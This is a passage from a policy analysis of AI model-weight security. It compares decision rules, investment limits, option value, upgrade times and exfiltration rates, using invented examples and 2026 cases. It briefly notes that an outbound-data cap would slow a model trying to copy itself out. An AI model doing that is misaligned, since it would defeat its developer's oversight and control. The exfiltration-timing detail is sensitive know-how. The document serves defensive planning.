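Minimax regret suits this question because it directly compares the two errors, over-securing and under-securing. It also avoids some of maximin's extreme caution. But in the example it leads to the middle level of security whether the chance of danger is one in a million or 99%, so, like maximin, it can ignore strong evidence.

Its answer can also change when someone adds an option that the developer will not choose. Suppose the developer could delete the model. It would lose 1,000 units if the model were ordinary, but only 200 if it were dangerous, because it could not have released a dangerous model anyway. The regrets would then be:

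| | Low | Middle | High | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if the model is ordinary | 0 | 47.5 | 481.5 | 980 |
| Regret if the model is dangerous | 1,800 | 610 | 450 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1,800 | 610 | 481.5 | 980 |

Adding the option to delete the model changes the choice under minimax regret from middle security to high security, which previously ranked second. The developer still doesn't delete the model, but having the option greatly increases the regret of choosing middle security if the model proves dangerous. Adding the option would not change the choice under expected loss or maximin.

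People can manipulate the result of minimax regret by changing which options are compared. A security team that wants more money could add an extreme option to the list, and a product team could argue for removing it. Before relying on minimax regret, a developer should list only options it would seriously consider and check whether removing one of the losing options changes the result. If it does, minimax regret is a poor basis for the decision.

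### A catastrophe on the other side

The analysis so far covers only one catastrophe, the theft of a dangerous model. Some people fear another, in which security rules slow a careful developer until a careless one overtakes it. The careless developer might then leave a dangerous model open to theft or release it without adequate safeguards.

Suppose this would also do 5,000 units of harm, and that it can happen only if models of this generation are dangerous. Suppose further that, in that case, middle security adds a 1% chance of it and high security a 10% chance. The losses for a dangerous model then become:

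| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before counting the rival | 2,000 | 810 | 650 |
| Added loss from being overtaken | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 860 | 1,150 |

Maximin now leads to middle security instead of high, and a chance below 10% would be enough to change the choice. Before counting the rival, high security was 160 units better than middle in the dangerous case. It loses that advantage once it makes the other catastrophe 3.2 percentage points more likely than middle security does, since 3.2% of 5,000 is 160.

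The effect on expected loss is smaller if danger is unlikely. At a 2% chance of danger, low security is still best, and the probability at which the developer should switch to middle security rises only from 3.8% to 4.0%. But high security is now never the best choice, however likely danger is, because middle security has a lower loss even when danger is certain.

The second catastrophe causes more trouble for someone who applies maximin to outcomes alone. Every level of security could end in disaster, so an instruction to avoid disaster rules out all of them. Sunstein makes this objection to the precautionary principle in general in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He argues that there are risks on every side, so anyone who tried to take precautions against all of them could neither act nor stay still.

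Gardiner's test of realism helps here, as long as the developer applies it to both catastrophes. The second happens only if security makes the developer lose its lead, the new leader is careless, and that carelessness causes a catastrophe. If each step has a one-in-three chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 3.7%. That is slightly more than the 3.2 points needed to change the maximin choice in the example, provided middle security adds no such risk. If each step has a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three is 0.8%, and high security remains the maximin choice.

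The first step is plausible for the leading companies, since Brundage thought none of them was more than a few months ahead. The other two rest almost entirely on argument. The first step also depends on which measures the developer adopts. Encryption that reduces speed by a few per cent is unlikely to erase a developer's lead of several months, but rules that keep researchers from sharing results might. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a good reason to avoid the measures that slow work the most, but a much weaker reason to leave the weights poorly protected.

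Sunstein makes a similar argument about lost benefits in *Maximin*. He urges caution about regulating technologies that might bring "miracles", meaning extremely large gains whose probability is low or unknown. His argument applies more strongly to a ban than to weight security, because a developer can guard the weights and still sell access to the model. It matters for security rules mainly when they delay a useful model or keep researchers from working with it.

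### The Gordon-Loeb limit

People who set company security budgets often use a simpler guide, which is to spend no more than 37% of the expected loss. The figure comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information.

In their model, *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, and *v* is the chance that the attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The expected loss without further spending is therefore *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is:

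**[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z***

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces an attack's chance of success, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should spend until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. For two families of formulas for *S*, they proved that the best amount is always less than *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss.

In one of their cases, the loss from a successful attack, *L*, is $400,000, and an attack is certain to succeed unless the firm spends more on security. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. This halves the chance of success and so reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Raising the spending to $150,000 would reduce the expected loss by another $40,000, which is less than the extra $50,000 spent.

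#### Why the limit does not settle the question

The 37% limit depends on how security spending reduces risk. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition can bring it close to 100%. This happens when spending keeps reducing risk at a nearly steady rate until almost none is left. A firm that spends $99 to remove an expected loss of $100 is still $1 better off.

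*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the 37% result from the original two formulas to a wide range of others. But Willemson's examples show that it does not hold for every formula, and nobody knows which formula describes attacks on AI developers.

Developers also often have to buy security in large pieces, since a tenth of an isolated data centre would not provide a tenth of the protection. In the worked example, at a 4% chance of danger, the expected loss under low security is 99.2 units. Middle security costs 60 units, about 60% of that amount, so a developer that applied the 37% limit would reject it, even though it is the better choice because it lowers the total to 97.2.

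Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm cared only about its average result, and they excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school at their university, presents their spending limit as a practical benchmark for executives and says that spending should "generally" stay below it. That may be good advice for protecting a customer list, but it gives a developer no reason to cap its spending on securing a model whose theft could kill people.

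A more useful result of theirs is that, in one family of formulas, firms should spend nothing on protecting information that is extremely easy to steal, because further spending would hardly make a theft less likely. In one version, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending was justified only when the chance of a successful attack was between about 10% and 70%. The same reasoning would apply to SL5 if, as some experts think, nothing can stop a top-priority state operation. The developer would then do better to spend the money on defending against attackers it can stop, or to avoid creating the model.

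### Whose losses count

Gordon and Loeb also counted only the firm's own losses from a breach. This is reasonable for a firm concerned with its own profits, but other people could suffer most of the harm from a stolen frontier model.

Suppose that theft of a dangerous model does 5,000 units of harm to everyone together but only 500 to its developer, while the 50 units from an ordinary model all fall on the developer. For a dangerous model, the developer then sees these losses:

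| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to everyone | 2,000 | 810 | 650 |
| Loss to the developer alone | 200 | 135 | 515 |

Under expected loss, a developer that counts only its own losses should move above low security if the chance of danger exceeds 42%, compared with 3.8% if it counts everyone's. Maximin and minimax regret both lead it to choose middle security, and none of the three rules ever leads it to choose high security. Even the most cautious rule does not protect the public well when the table leaves out most of the harm.

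Moving a dangerous model from middle to high security benefits society but leaves the developer worse off. The move costs the developer 440 units and prevents 600 units of expected harm, so society gains 160. But the developer would have borne only 60 of those 600 units, so it loses 380 overall. To get high security, a government would have to order it, pay the developer at least 380 units, or make the developer liable for the harm to others.

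Liability works only if somebody discovers the theft and connects it to the harm. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a hack. The company could then avoid both liability and damage to its reputation, even if the theft hurt its users or the country's security. If half of all thefts stayed secret and cost the developer nothing, the probability of danger at which it should leave low security would rise from 42% to about 96%. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability would leave out some of the harm even if every theft were discovered.

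Security can also cost the public less than it costs the developer, because revenue that moves to a rival is not a loss to society. If 100 of the 440 extra units of cost for high security were revenue lost to rivals, the public should want the move from middle to high security once the chance of danger reached 56%, instead of 73%. A developer that counts only its own losses therefore overstates the cost of security to society, as well as understating the harm it prevents.

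## Counting the value of keeping the choice open

The three decision rules treat the choice of a security level as final, but a developer usually gets to choose again. It can relax security after reassuring tests or tighten it after alarming ones, though tightening helps only if nobody has already taken the weights. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value keeping such a choice open, using the example of whether to develop wild land.

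### The planner and the wild land

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural areas whose value is not yet known. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is permanent, or leave it alone and decide again later. If the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone has extra value beyond its ordinary benefits. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value **quasi-option value**. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

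Suppose the land will later be worth either 10 or 0 if left alone, with equal chances, and 6 if developed. A planner who must decide today compares an average of 5 with a certain 6 and develops. A planner who can wait for the answer gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. Leaving the land alone therefore has a quasi-option value of 2. In general:

**quasi-option value = average of the better result − better of the two averages**

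The value of keeping the choice open can't be negative, because someone who learns the truth is free to ignore it. This value also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to a developer that only minimises expected loss.

In *Option Value* (1989), Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly invented case about a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of western Mexico. The plant comes up every year without replanting and resists several diseases, so breeders might one day use it to make maize cheaper. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit. On average, preservation would bring $0.763 billion in later benefits and development $3.111 billion, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. The planner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $328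 million.

This bonus, which Hanemann examined in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), is the value of the coming information to someone who has kept the choice open. The information is useless once the planner has built on the land.

### A two-period example for model weights

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Theft of a dangerous model causes 1,000 units of damage, and theft of a harmless one causes none. There are two periods. In each period without strong security, there is a 20% chance that someone steals the weights, whether or not the model is dangerous. Strong security costs 19 units a period and stops every theft. The developer notices any theft. All the numbers are invented.

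| Expected loss | Secure from the start | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns nothing between periods | 38 | 35.2 |
| Tests reveal after period one whether the model is dangerous | 20.9 | 21.52 |
| Saving from the tests | 17.1 | 13.68 |

Without test results, leaving the model unsecured for one period costs 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 units on average, slightly more than the 19 units it costs to secure it. A developer that secures the model from the start pays 19 twice, or 38. One that waits loses 20 on average in the first period. It then has an 80% chance of still having something to protect, so security in the second period costs 0.8 × 19 = 15.2 on average. Its total is 35.2, which is 2.8 less than securing the model from the start.

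If tests show after the first period whether the model is dangerous, the developer that secured it from the start pays 19 in the first period and another 19 in the second only if the model is dangerous, which adds 1.9 on average. The developer that waited still loses 20 in the first period. It pays for security in the second only if the model is dangerous and nobody has stolen it, which adds an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 19 = 1.52. Securing the model from the start is now cheaper by 0.62.

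The prospect of information shifts the comparison by 2.8 + 0.62 = 3.42 units in favour of security. This shift is the quasi-option value, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, also expresses as the change in the gap between the two actions. In the land problem, it equals everything that information saves a planner who left the land alone. With weights, it is only part of the equivalent saving, because a developer that leaves them exposed may avoid theft and still be able to use the test results. In this example that happens 80% of the time, so the quasi-option value is the other 20% of the 17.1 units that the tests save a secured developer.

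A developer should not add the 3.42 to its accounts as a further benefit of security, because the figures of 20.9 and 21.52 already include it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a textbook by Freeman and others that makes the same point: someone who has compared the full plans, including what they would do after each possible result, has no reason to calculate the bonus separately. The separate calculation is useful mainly for showing what a simpler comparison leaves out.

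The bonus also changes very few decisions. With the other numbers unchanged, it alters the choice only if the harm from theft of a dangerous model is between about 969 and 1,140 units. Above that range, the developer should secure the model from the start whether or not information is coming, and below it the developer should wait in either case. The uncertainty about the harm is far wider than this range, so most developers would gain more from estimating the harm better than from calculating the bonus. The OECD describes a similar result from a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

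### When the bonus shrinks or changes sides

The next table changes one assumption at a time. A negative bonus favours waiting.

| | Secure from the start | Wait one period | Bonus for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, with test results | 20.9 | 21.52 | 3.42 |
| No information arrives | 38 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Theft goes unnoticed | 20.9 | 21.9 | 3.0 |
| The developer cannot relax security | 38 | 21.52 | −13.68 |

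The bonus disappears without test results. In this example, securing from the start is cheaper only if the tests give an answer at least 82% of the time, assuming they can fail whichever choice the developer made.

**Unnoticed theft.** A developer that cannot detect theft may spend money protecting weights that a thief already has. With test results, this raises the cost of waiting from 21.52 to 21.9. Without them, the developer would do better to leave the model unsecured in the second period too, because the 20% chance that the weights have already been stolen means security is not worth its cost. Waiting then costs 36. The bonus falls from 3.42 to 3.0, but the advantage of securing the model from the start rises from 0.62 to 1.0, so poor detection strengthens the case for early security. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Guillouet and Martimort (2019) make a similar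 distinction for irreversible catastrophes. If people know at once that they have passed a point of no return, the best plan remains the best over time. They treat the case in which nobody knows as a deeper kind of uncertainty.

If a developer cannot relax security once it is in place, a reassuring test result saves it nothing. A developer that waited can still use the result, so the bonus for keeping the choice open now goes to waiting and becomes much larger. This can happen even when relaxing security is not legally or physically impossible. In the example, waiting becomes the cheaper choice once the chance that security stays on for a second period after the model has proved harmless exceeds about 3.6%. The wartime patent orders and the backlog of classified records suggest that the real chance can be far higher.

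Strong security can also delay the test results a developer is waiting for. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that what a planner learns does not depend on what the planner does first. This is reasonable for land, because botanists can study a plant without anyone building on its habitat. It is less reasonable for AI models if security rules keep outside testers away or make safety staff wait for access. The 3.6% limit applies here too, since a developer that has no result yet will keep paying for security. A company that secures a model early should therefore give its testers priority access, or it may lose the benefit it was paying for.

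Small changes to the example can change its result, so a real developer should not take 82% or 3.6% as a target. The example also treats security as either on or off, when in practice it comes in degrees. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions needed modification when the planner could choose any amount of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more situations than economists generally recognise. It also identifies an exception for people who are very unwilling to accept worse results in one period in return for better ones in another.

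### When security is the irreversible choice

A developer that pays for a secure building cannot recover the money if a test later shows that the building was unnecessary. Economists have long used the same reasoning to argue for delaying business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) writes that most investment spending is largely irreversible, but that a firm can usually postpone it and wait for news about prices and costs. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this idea in a 1994 book, where they treated the chance to invest later as an asset. A firm that invests now gives up that asset, so the asset's value is part of the cost of investing.

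Even a project with a good expected return can be worth postponing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and later returns either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Investing now brings an average profit of 1. If the firm waits a period, it learns the return first and invests only if it will be 4, which brings a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Waiting is better unless the firm discounts later profits by more than a third.

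According to Traeger, Mensink and Requate corrected Fisher's argument that this option value and the environmental economists' bonus were equivalent. The bonus measures what learning is worth to someone who has waited. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much more someone can gain when they are able to wait than when they must act now or never. Both lead to the same decision when used properly.

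To see the effect on weight security, suppose that the 38 units in the example consist of 10 for setting up and 14 for each period of operation. The total for two periods is unchanged, but the 10 is now sunk, meaning that the developer can't recover it. With test results after the first period, the costs are:

- **Secure from the start:** 10 + 14 + 0.1 × 14 = 25.4
- **Wait one period:** 20 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 24 = 21.92

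Waiting is now better by 3.48 units. A set-up cost of just over 1.5 units, about 4% of the total, would be enough to make waiting the cheaper choice. This calculation should include only the cost of the parts of the set-up that the developer cannot reuse for a later model.

Climate policy has the same two effects. According to the OECD chapter, waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending, but warming continues in the meantime and some of the damage is permanent. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, builds both effects into one model of when to adopt a policy. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that the effect of sunk costs is often the larger of the two. In another abstract, Sims adds that political inflexibility, like sunk costs, gives a government more reason to wait, because it cannot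 easily repeal a policy once it has adopted it.

This finding may not apply to weights. Greenhouse gases build up gradually, so a year's delay adds only a little to the total, but a thief can take a whole model in one break-in. For weights, sunk costs would be the larger effect only if theft during the delay were unlikely or the set-up were very expensive. Sims's point about inflexibility still applies, because a law that requires strong security and has no procedure for relaxing it makes a reversible precaution irreversible.

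The argument for starting with high security is strongest for measures that a developer can later switch off, such as access limits, approval rules, encryption and caps on outgoing data. It is much weaker for an isolated data centre that the developer would not otherwise need.

### Buying the option without using it

A developer can also pay to make strong security available later without imposing it now. The SL5 Task Force at the Institute for Security and Technology takes this approach so that American companies could activate SL5 within months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's original report, proposes a similar government policy, in which the United States would develop the tools for SL5 even if nobody deploys all of them immediately.

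The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows how different preparing for SL5 is from working under it. They concentrated on measures that a company cannot add on short notice.

| | Preparing for SL5 | Working under SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ask suppliers to design in protections and write them into purchase contracts | Run only tested and signed code near the weights |
| Buildings | Choose sites and build shielded rooms | Admit staff without an escort only if they hold the highest internal clearance, and never one person alone |
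| Staff | Set up background checks and a team to deal with insider threats | Monitor people closely and restrict some of them even after they leave |
| Training runs | Look for methods that need little data to move between sites | Keep each protected group of machines in one building and carry large transfers out on encrypted disks |

Most of the lost research time would come from the measures in the right-hand column, while a company that only prepares can go on working as before. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once, on the machines that hold protected weights. They also warn that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible, and suggest a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical disks.

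#### What preparation is worth

We can use the two-period example to estimate how much a developer should pay for this option. Suppose the strong security does not exist yet in the first period. The developer can prepare, which lets it switch the security on in the second period for 19 units. Or it can do nothing and stay exposed in both periods, at an expected cost of 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36.

If tests reveal the danger after the first period, a prepared developer's expected cost falls to 21.52, so preparation is worth up to 14.48 units. It is worth only 0.8 if no information arrives, because the expected cost then falls only to 35.2. Almost all the value of preparation therefore comes from knowing when to use it. Preparation does not reduce the expected loss of 20 in the first period, so a company preparing for SL5 still needs reasonable security in the meantime.

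Preparation is also valuable only if the developer is willing to use it. If an approaching product launch and objections from its researchers mean there is only a 50% chance that the developer would switch the security on after an alarming result, preparation is worth half as much, about 7.2 units.

#### What preparation costs

Nevo claims that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. This is plausible for designs, prototypes and purchase contracts, though they take up engineers' time. It is less convincing for buildings. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is the kind of sunk cost Dixit and Pindyck describe. A country that built them before knowing whether any model needed SL5 would have spent most of the money needed to use the option just to keep it open.

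Nevo's plan reduces this risk by beginning with a feasibility study, then building small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones, and starting full-scale construction only after the pilots succeed. The pilots could run sensitive work for government customers and, in an emergency, securely house models discovered to be dangerous only after training. Each stage provides information before the next, more expensive one begins, and a pilot with paying customers recovers some of its cost even if no emergency comes.

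Some cheap preparations are worth making early because the chance to make them expires. Chip designers have to include security features before they finalise a design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for some protections that would be built into the chip itself under SL5, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Requesting these features now costs a developer little, although the chips may cost more. If the developer asks after the design is final, it has to wait for another generation of chips or use software to work around the missing features.

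Nobody seems to have published a total price for the preparations short of full-scale construction. Part of it would be hard to price, because Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help or new legal powers. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Research on these two questions costs far less than a data centre, and the answers would show whether the option is available.

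## Comparing the time to upgrade with the time to steal

A plan to strengthen security later works only if the developer can carry it out before someone steals the weights. The upgrade latency, which is the time between deciding on a higher security level and having it in force, is months for defences against organised criminals and years for defences against the most capable states. Copying a finished model out of a poorly controlled network can take less than half an hour.

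### How long an upgrade takes

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. The timeline is an estimate of what should be possible, and no company appears to have reported how long the full list took to introduce.

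Anthropic made a comparable upgrade in 2025, to level 3 (ASL-3) of its own AI Safety Levels scale. ASL-3 protects weights against most attackers other than states that specifically target the company. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 but that its next models might. Three months later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether that model needed it. It did so partly to test and refine the protections before they became necessary.

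The work involved more than 100 new controls, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security and related roles. The whole upgrade probably took longer than three months, since outside auditors had time to review an initial design and suggest changes. It was still unfinished when Anthropic activated it. The company described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary and still had to remove some exceptions to its controls. A developer may therefore announce a higher security level some time before it has the full protection.

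SL5 takes much longer because a company has to construct buildings, order new chips and vet staff before it can switch on the rest. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and these are its slowest items:

- **Sites.** The protected rooms need an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding that stops electromagnetic signals from escaping. Builders should design in as much of the shielding as they can.
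- **Hardware.** Chip makers need years to develop the required security features. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time.
- **Staff.** A company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels. For the top two, it would interview both the candidate and people who know them, and it would repeat the checks for the highest level every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois would allow.

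The task force wants a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, once all this exists. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the goal at three to six months. Nobody has tried it, and the draft leaves out many other controls that SL5 would require, so the real time could be longer.

| Upgrade | Estimated time | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| To SL3 | 6–12 months | RAND's design goal for its 262 controls |
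| To SL5, starting without preparation | About 2–3 years | The task force's 2028 or 2029 target, counted from 2026 |
| To SL5, once prepared | 3–6 months | The task force's aim |

Even the target date may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of SL5 to be a company close to automating AI research, because a state would have strong reasons to steal its models. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks it likely that, on the present course, companies will reach that stage before they reach SL5. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security would require investments "starting today" if AI advanced rapidly.

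### How long it takes to copy the weights

The time a thief needs to send a file out of a network follows from two numbers:

**transfer time = file size ÷ outbound rate**

A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Transferring it at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

| Outbound rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
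| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

A developer can't easily make its model smaller, but it can limit how fast data leaves its network. At 1 megabit a second, stealing the weights takes about as long as open-weight developers currently take to match an ordinary frontier model, so an equally capable model might be free to download by the time the theft is complete.

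A limit on outgoing data can help expose a theft or slow it down. The limit Anthropic described in 2025 relied mainly on detection. Unusual traffic would alert the security systems, which could then block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limit over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish before someone noticed. Under SL5, hardware would enforce a fixed cap on everything leaving the machines that hold the weights. The cap would slow a thief even if nobody noticed the theft, and it would equally slow a model that tried to copy itself out.

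How low to set the cap on outbound data depends on what the developer uses the model for, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet specified a level. Suppose 100,000 people are using a public chatbot at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about 4.5 bytes per token. The service needs an outbound rate of about 180 megabits a second, which would carry 2 terabytes in 25 hours. A thief who took over the whole line would cut off every customer and soon be noticed, but one who used only 1% of it would need about 103 days. A cap can therefore protect a research model with few users much better than a popular product.

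Developers can lower the cap by sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area, combining results, and moving data-heavy systems inside that area. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than everything the model has to send out, and they say that a developer otherwise needs other controls.

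The calculation also has to use the right file size and transfer rate. A thief who accepts a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would need 46 days instead of 185. The copy that leaked from Mistral's customer was also compressed. If the developer keeps copies at ten sites, each with its own 1-megabit line, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the full-size file from each and finish in 19 days. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from stealing a disk. For rooms where protected material is kept outside locked containers, the SL5 draft therefore refers to a government standard that requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

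#### An intruder who is already inside

RAND's scale describes operations that last from several days to several years, including the time spent getting in. An intruder who entered the network last year has already done that work and can wait until the developer trains something worth stealing. An employee with the right permissions doesn't need to break in. For both, stealing the weights takes little longer than transferring them, so the developer may have less time to react than RAND's figures imply.

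Some controls limit what intruders can do with access they already have. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Someone who takes over one employee's account therefore can't copy the weights at will. But ASL-3 doesn't cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A developer that upgrades in response to an alarming test result should also search for intruders already in the network, because stronger outer defences will not remove them.

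### The chance of a theft during the upgrade

If the risk of theft stays constant while the developer upgrades, the chance of at least one theft in that time is:

**chance of theft = 1 − exp(−hazard × latency)**

The hazard is the yearly rate of successful thefts under the current security, and the latency is in years. A hazard of 0.1 means one theft every ten years on average. The formula comes from dividing the upgrade into many short periods, each with a small chance of theft. The probability of no theft during the whole upgrade is the product of the probabilities of no theft in each period. As the periods get shorter, this product approaches exp(−hazard × latency), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

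If an upgrade takes nine months (0.75 years) and we assume a theft hazard of 0.1 per year, the chance that someone steals the weights before the upgrade is finished is 1 − exp(−0.075), or about 7%. If we assume a hazard of 0.3 per year, the chance is about 20%.

| Time to upgrade | Hazard of 0.1 a year | Hazard of 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 4.9% | 14% |
| 9 months | 7.2% | 20% |
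| 12 months | 9.5% | 26% |
| 30 months | 22% | 53% |

The true risk can be higher, because the exposure window, the period in which a model exists without the protection it needs, starts when training produces a dangerous model. The developer has to test the model to learn that it is dangerous, so the window starts before the decision to upgrade. Anthropic found that testing takes longer as models get closer to its thresholds. If testing takes two months and the upgrade takes nine, the window is 11 months, and a hazard of 0.3 gives a 24% chance of theft.

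An intruder who is already inside makes a fast upgrade less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one is present and takes the model immediately, and otherwise the hazard is 0.1 per year. Shortening the upgrade from nine months to one then cuts the chance of theft from 16.5% to 10.7%. Without the possible intruder, the same change would cut it from 7.2% to 0.8%.

Gradual upgrades reduce the risk, since each new control helps as soon as it works. If the hazard falls steadily from 0.3 to zero over nine months, the chance of theft is about 11% instead of 20%. A developer should therefore begin with the controls that reduce the hazard most for each week they take.

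Starting early also greatly reduces the risk. If the developer begins its nine-month upgrade six months before the dangerous model exists, the model is exposed for three months instead of nine. At a hazard of 0.3, this lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 7%, the same reduction as cutting the hazard by two-thirds but starting only once the model exists.

The required security level may also rise during the upgrade. If benchmark capabilities double every four months, as the British assessment cited in *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests, they grow almost fivefold during a nine-month upgrade. A developer that plans only for its current model could finish the work and find that its next model needs stronger security.

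### How much warning there was in 2026

Two models released in April 2026 show how much time a developer might get. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Observers disagree about whether these results were a surprise. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the results followed a long-standing trend. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research organisation, calls the two models a "significant jump" in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks autonomously.

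Meserole's clearest numbers are for ordinary programming. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos.

His evidence on hacking is harder to use for forecasting. An AI system found and fixed a flaw in a common database program in 2024. In spring 2025, a team at Berkeley used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and that summer Google's system found about 20. These cases show growing ability, but different teams searched different software with different tools, so nobody could have extrapolated from them to what Mythos would do in April 2026. CyBench cannot settle the dispute either, because a model that completes every task might be slightly or far above the highest level the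 test can measure.

The disagreement matters less for security planning than it seems. IFP also thinks there was more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level. If RAND's estimate is right, a company that took the warning seriously in early 2025 could have finished an upgrade to SL3 by April 2026, but not to SL5.

A warning also has to lead to action. IFP found that the US government was largely unprepared when the models appeared. The federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

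There is little public evidence of how well Anthropic protected the weights of Mythos Preview when it finished training the model. If the leading companies were at about SL3, as informed observers thought, their security may have suited a model that mainly attracted criminals, but it would not have been enough against a state that made the weights a priority. The contractors used Mythos without authorisation for several weeks, which suggests gaps in Anthropic's access controls.

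OpenAI had less time with GPT-6 Astra, the model that took over the AI Security Institute's hardened test network. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach "Critical", the highest level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had also halted internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

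The step from High to Critical took about seven months, near the short end of RAND's estimate for reaching SL3. The public warning about Astra came only 25 days before OpenAI confirmed its level. Twenty-five days is too short for any of the upgrades described above, even activating an SL5 system that a company has already prepared. OpenAI's staff probably had earlier indications, but the public dates do not show when.

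Trends gave at least a year's warning that some model would become dangerous, while tests of a particular model gave much less. A developer that waits for the test result before starting a long upgrade is therefore likely to leave a dangerous model inadequately secured for months. Starting when trends indicate danger avoids much of that exposure, but the developer may end up securing a model that turns out to be harmless.

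### What a developer can do in the meantime

A developer that discovers a dangerous model before its security is ready can still reduce the risk by using the model less.

| Stopgap | What it achieves | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the training run | No more capable version comes into existence | Copies saved before the stop | Idle chips and lost time |
| Cut access | Fewer people and accounts can reach the weights | Weights within reach of an intruder who needs no account | Slower research and safety testing |
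| Keep the model offline | Nobody can take the weights through the network | Disks that someone could carry away | Little or no use of the model |
| Delay release | Fewer servers hold the weights | Every copy inside the company | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead |

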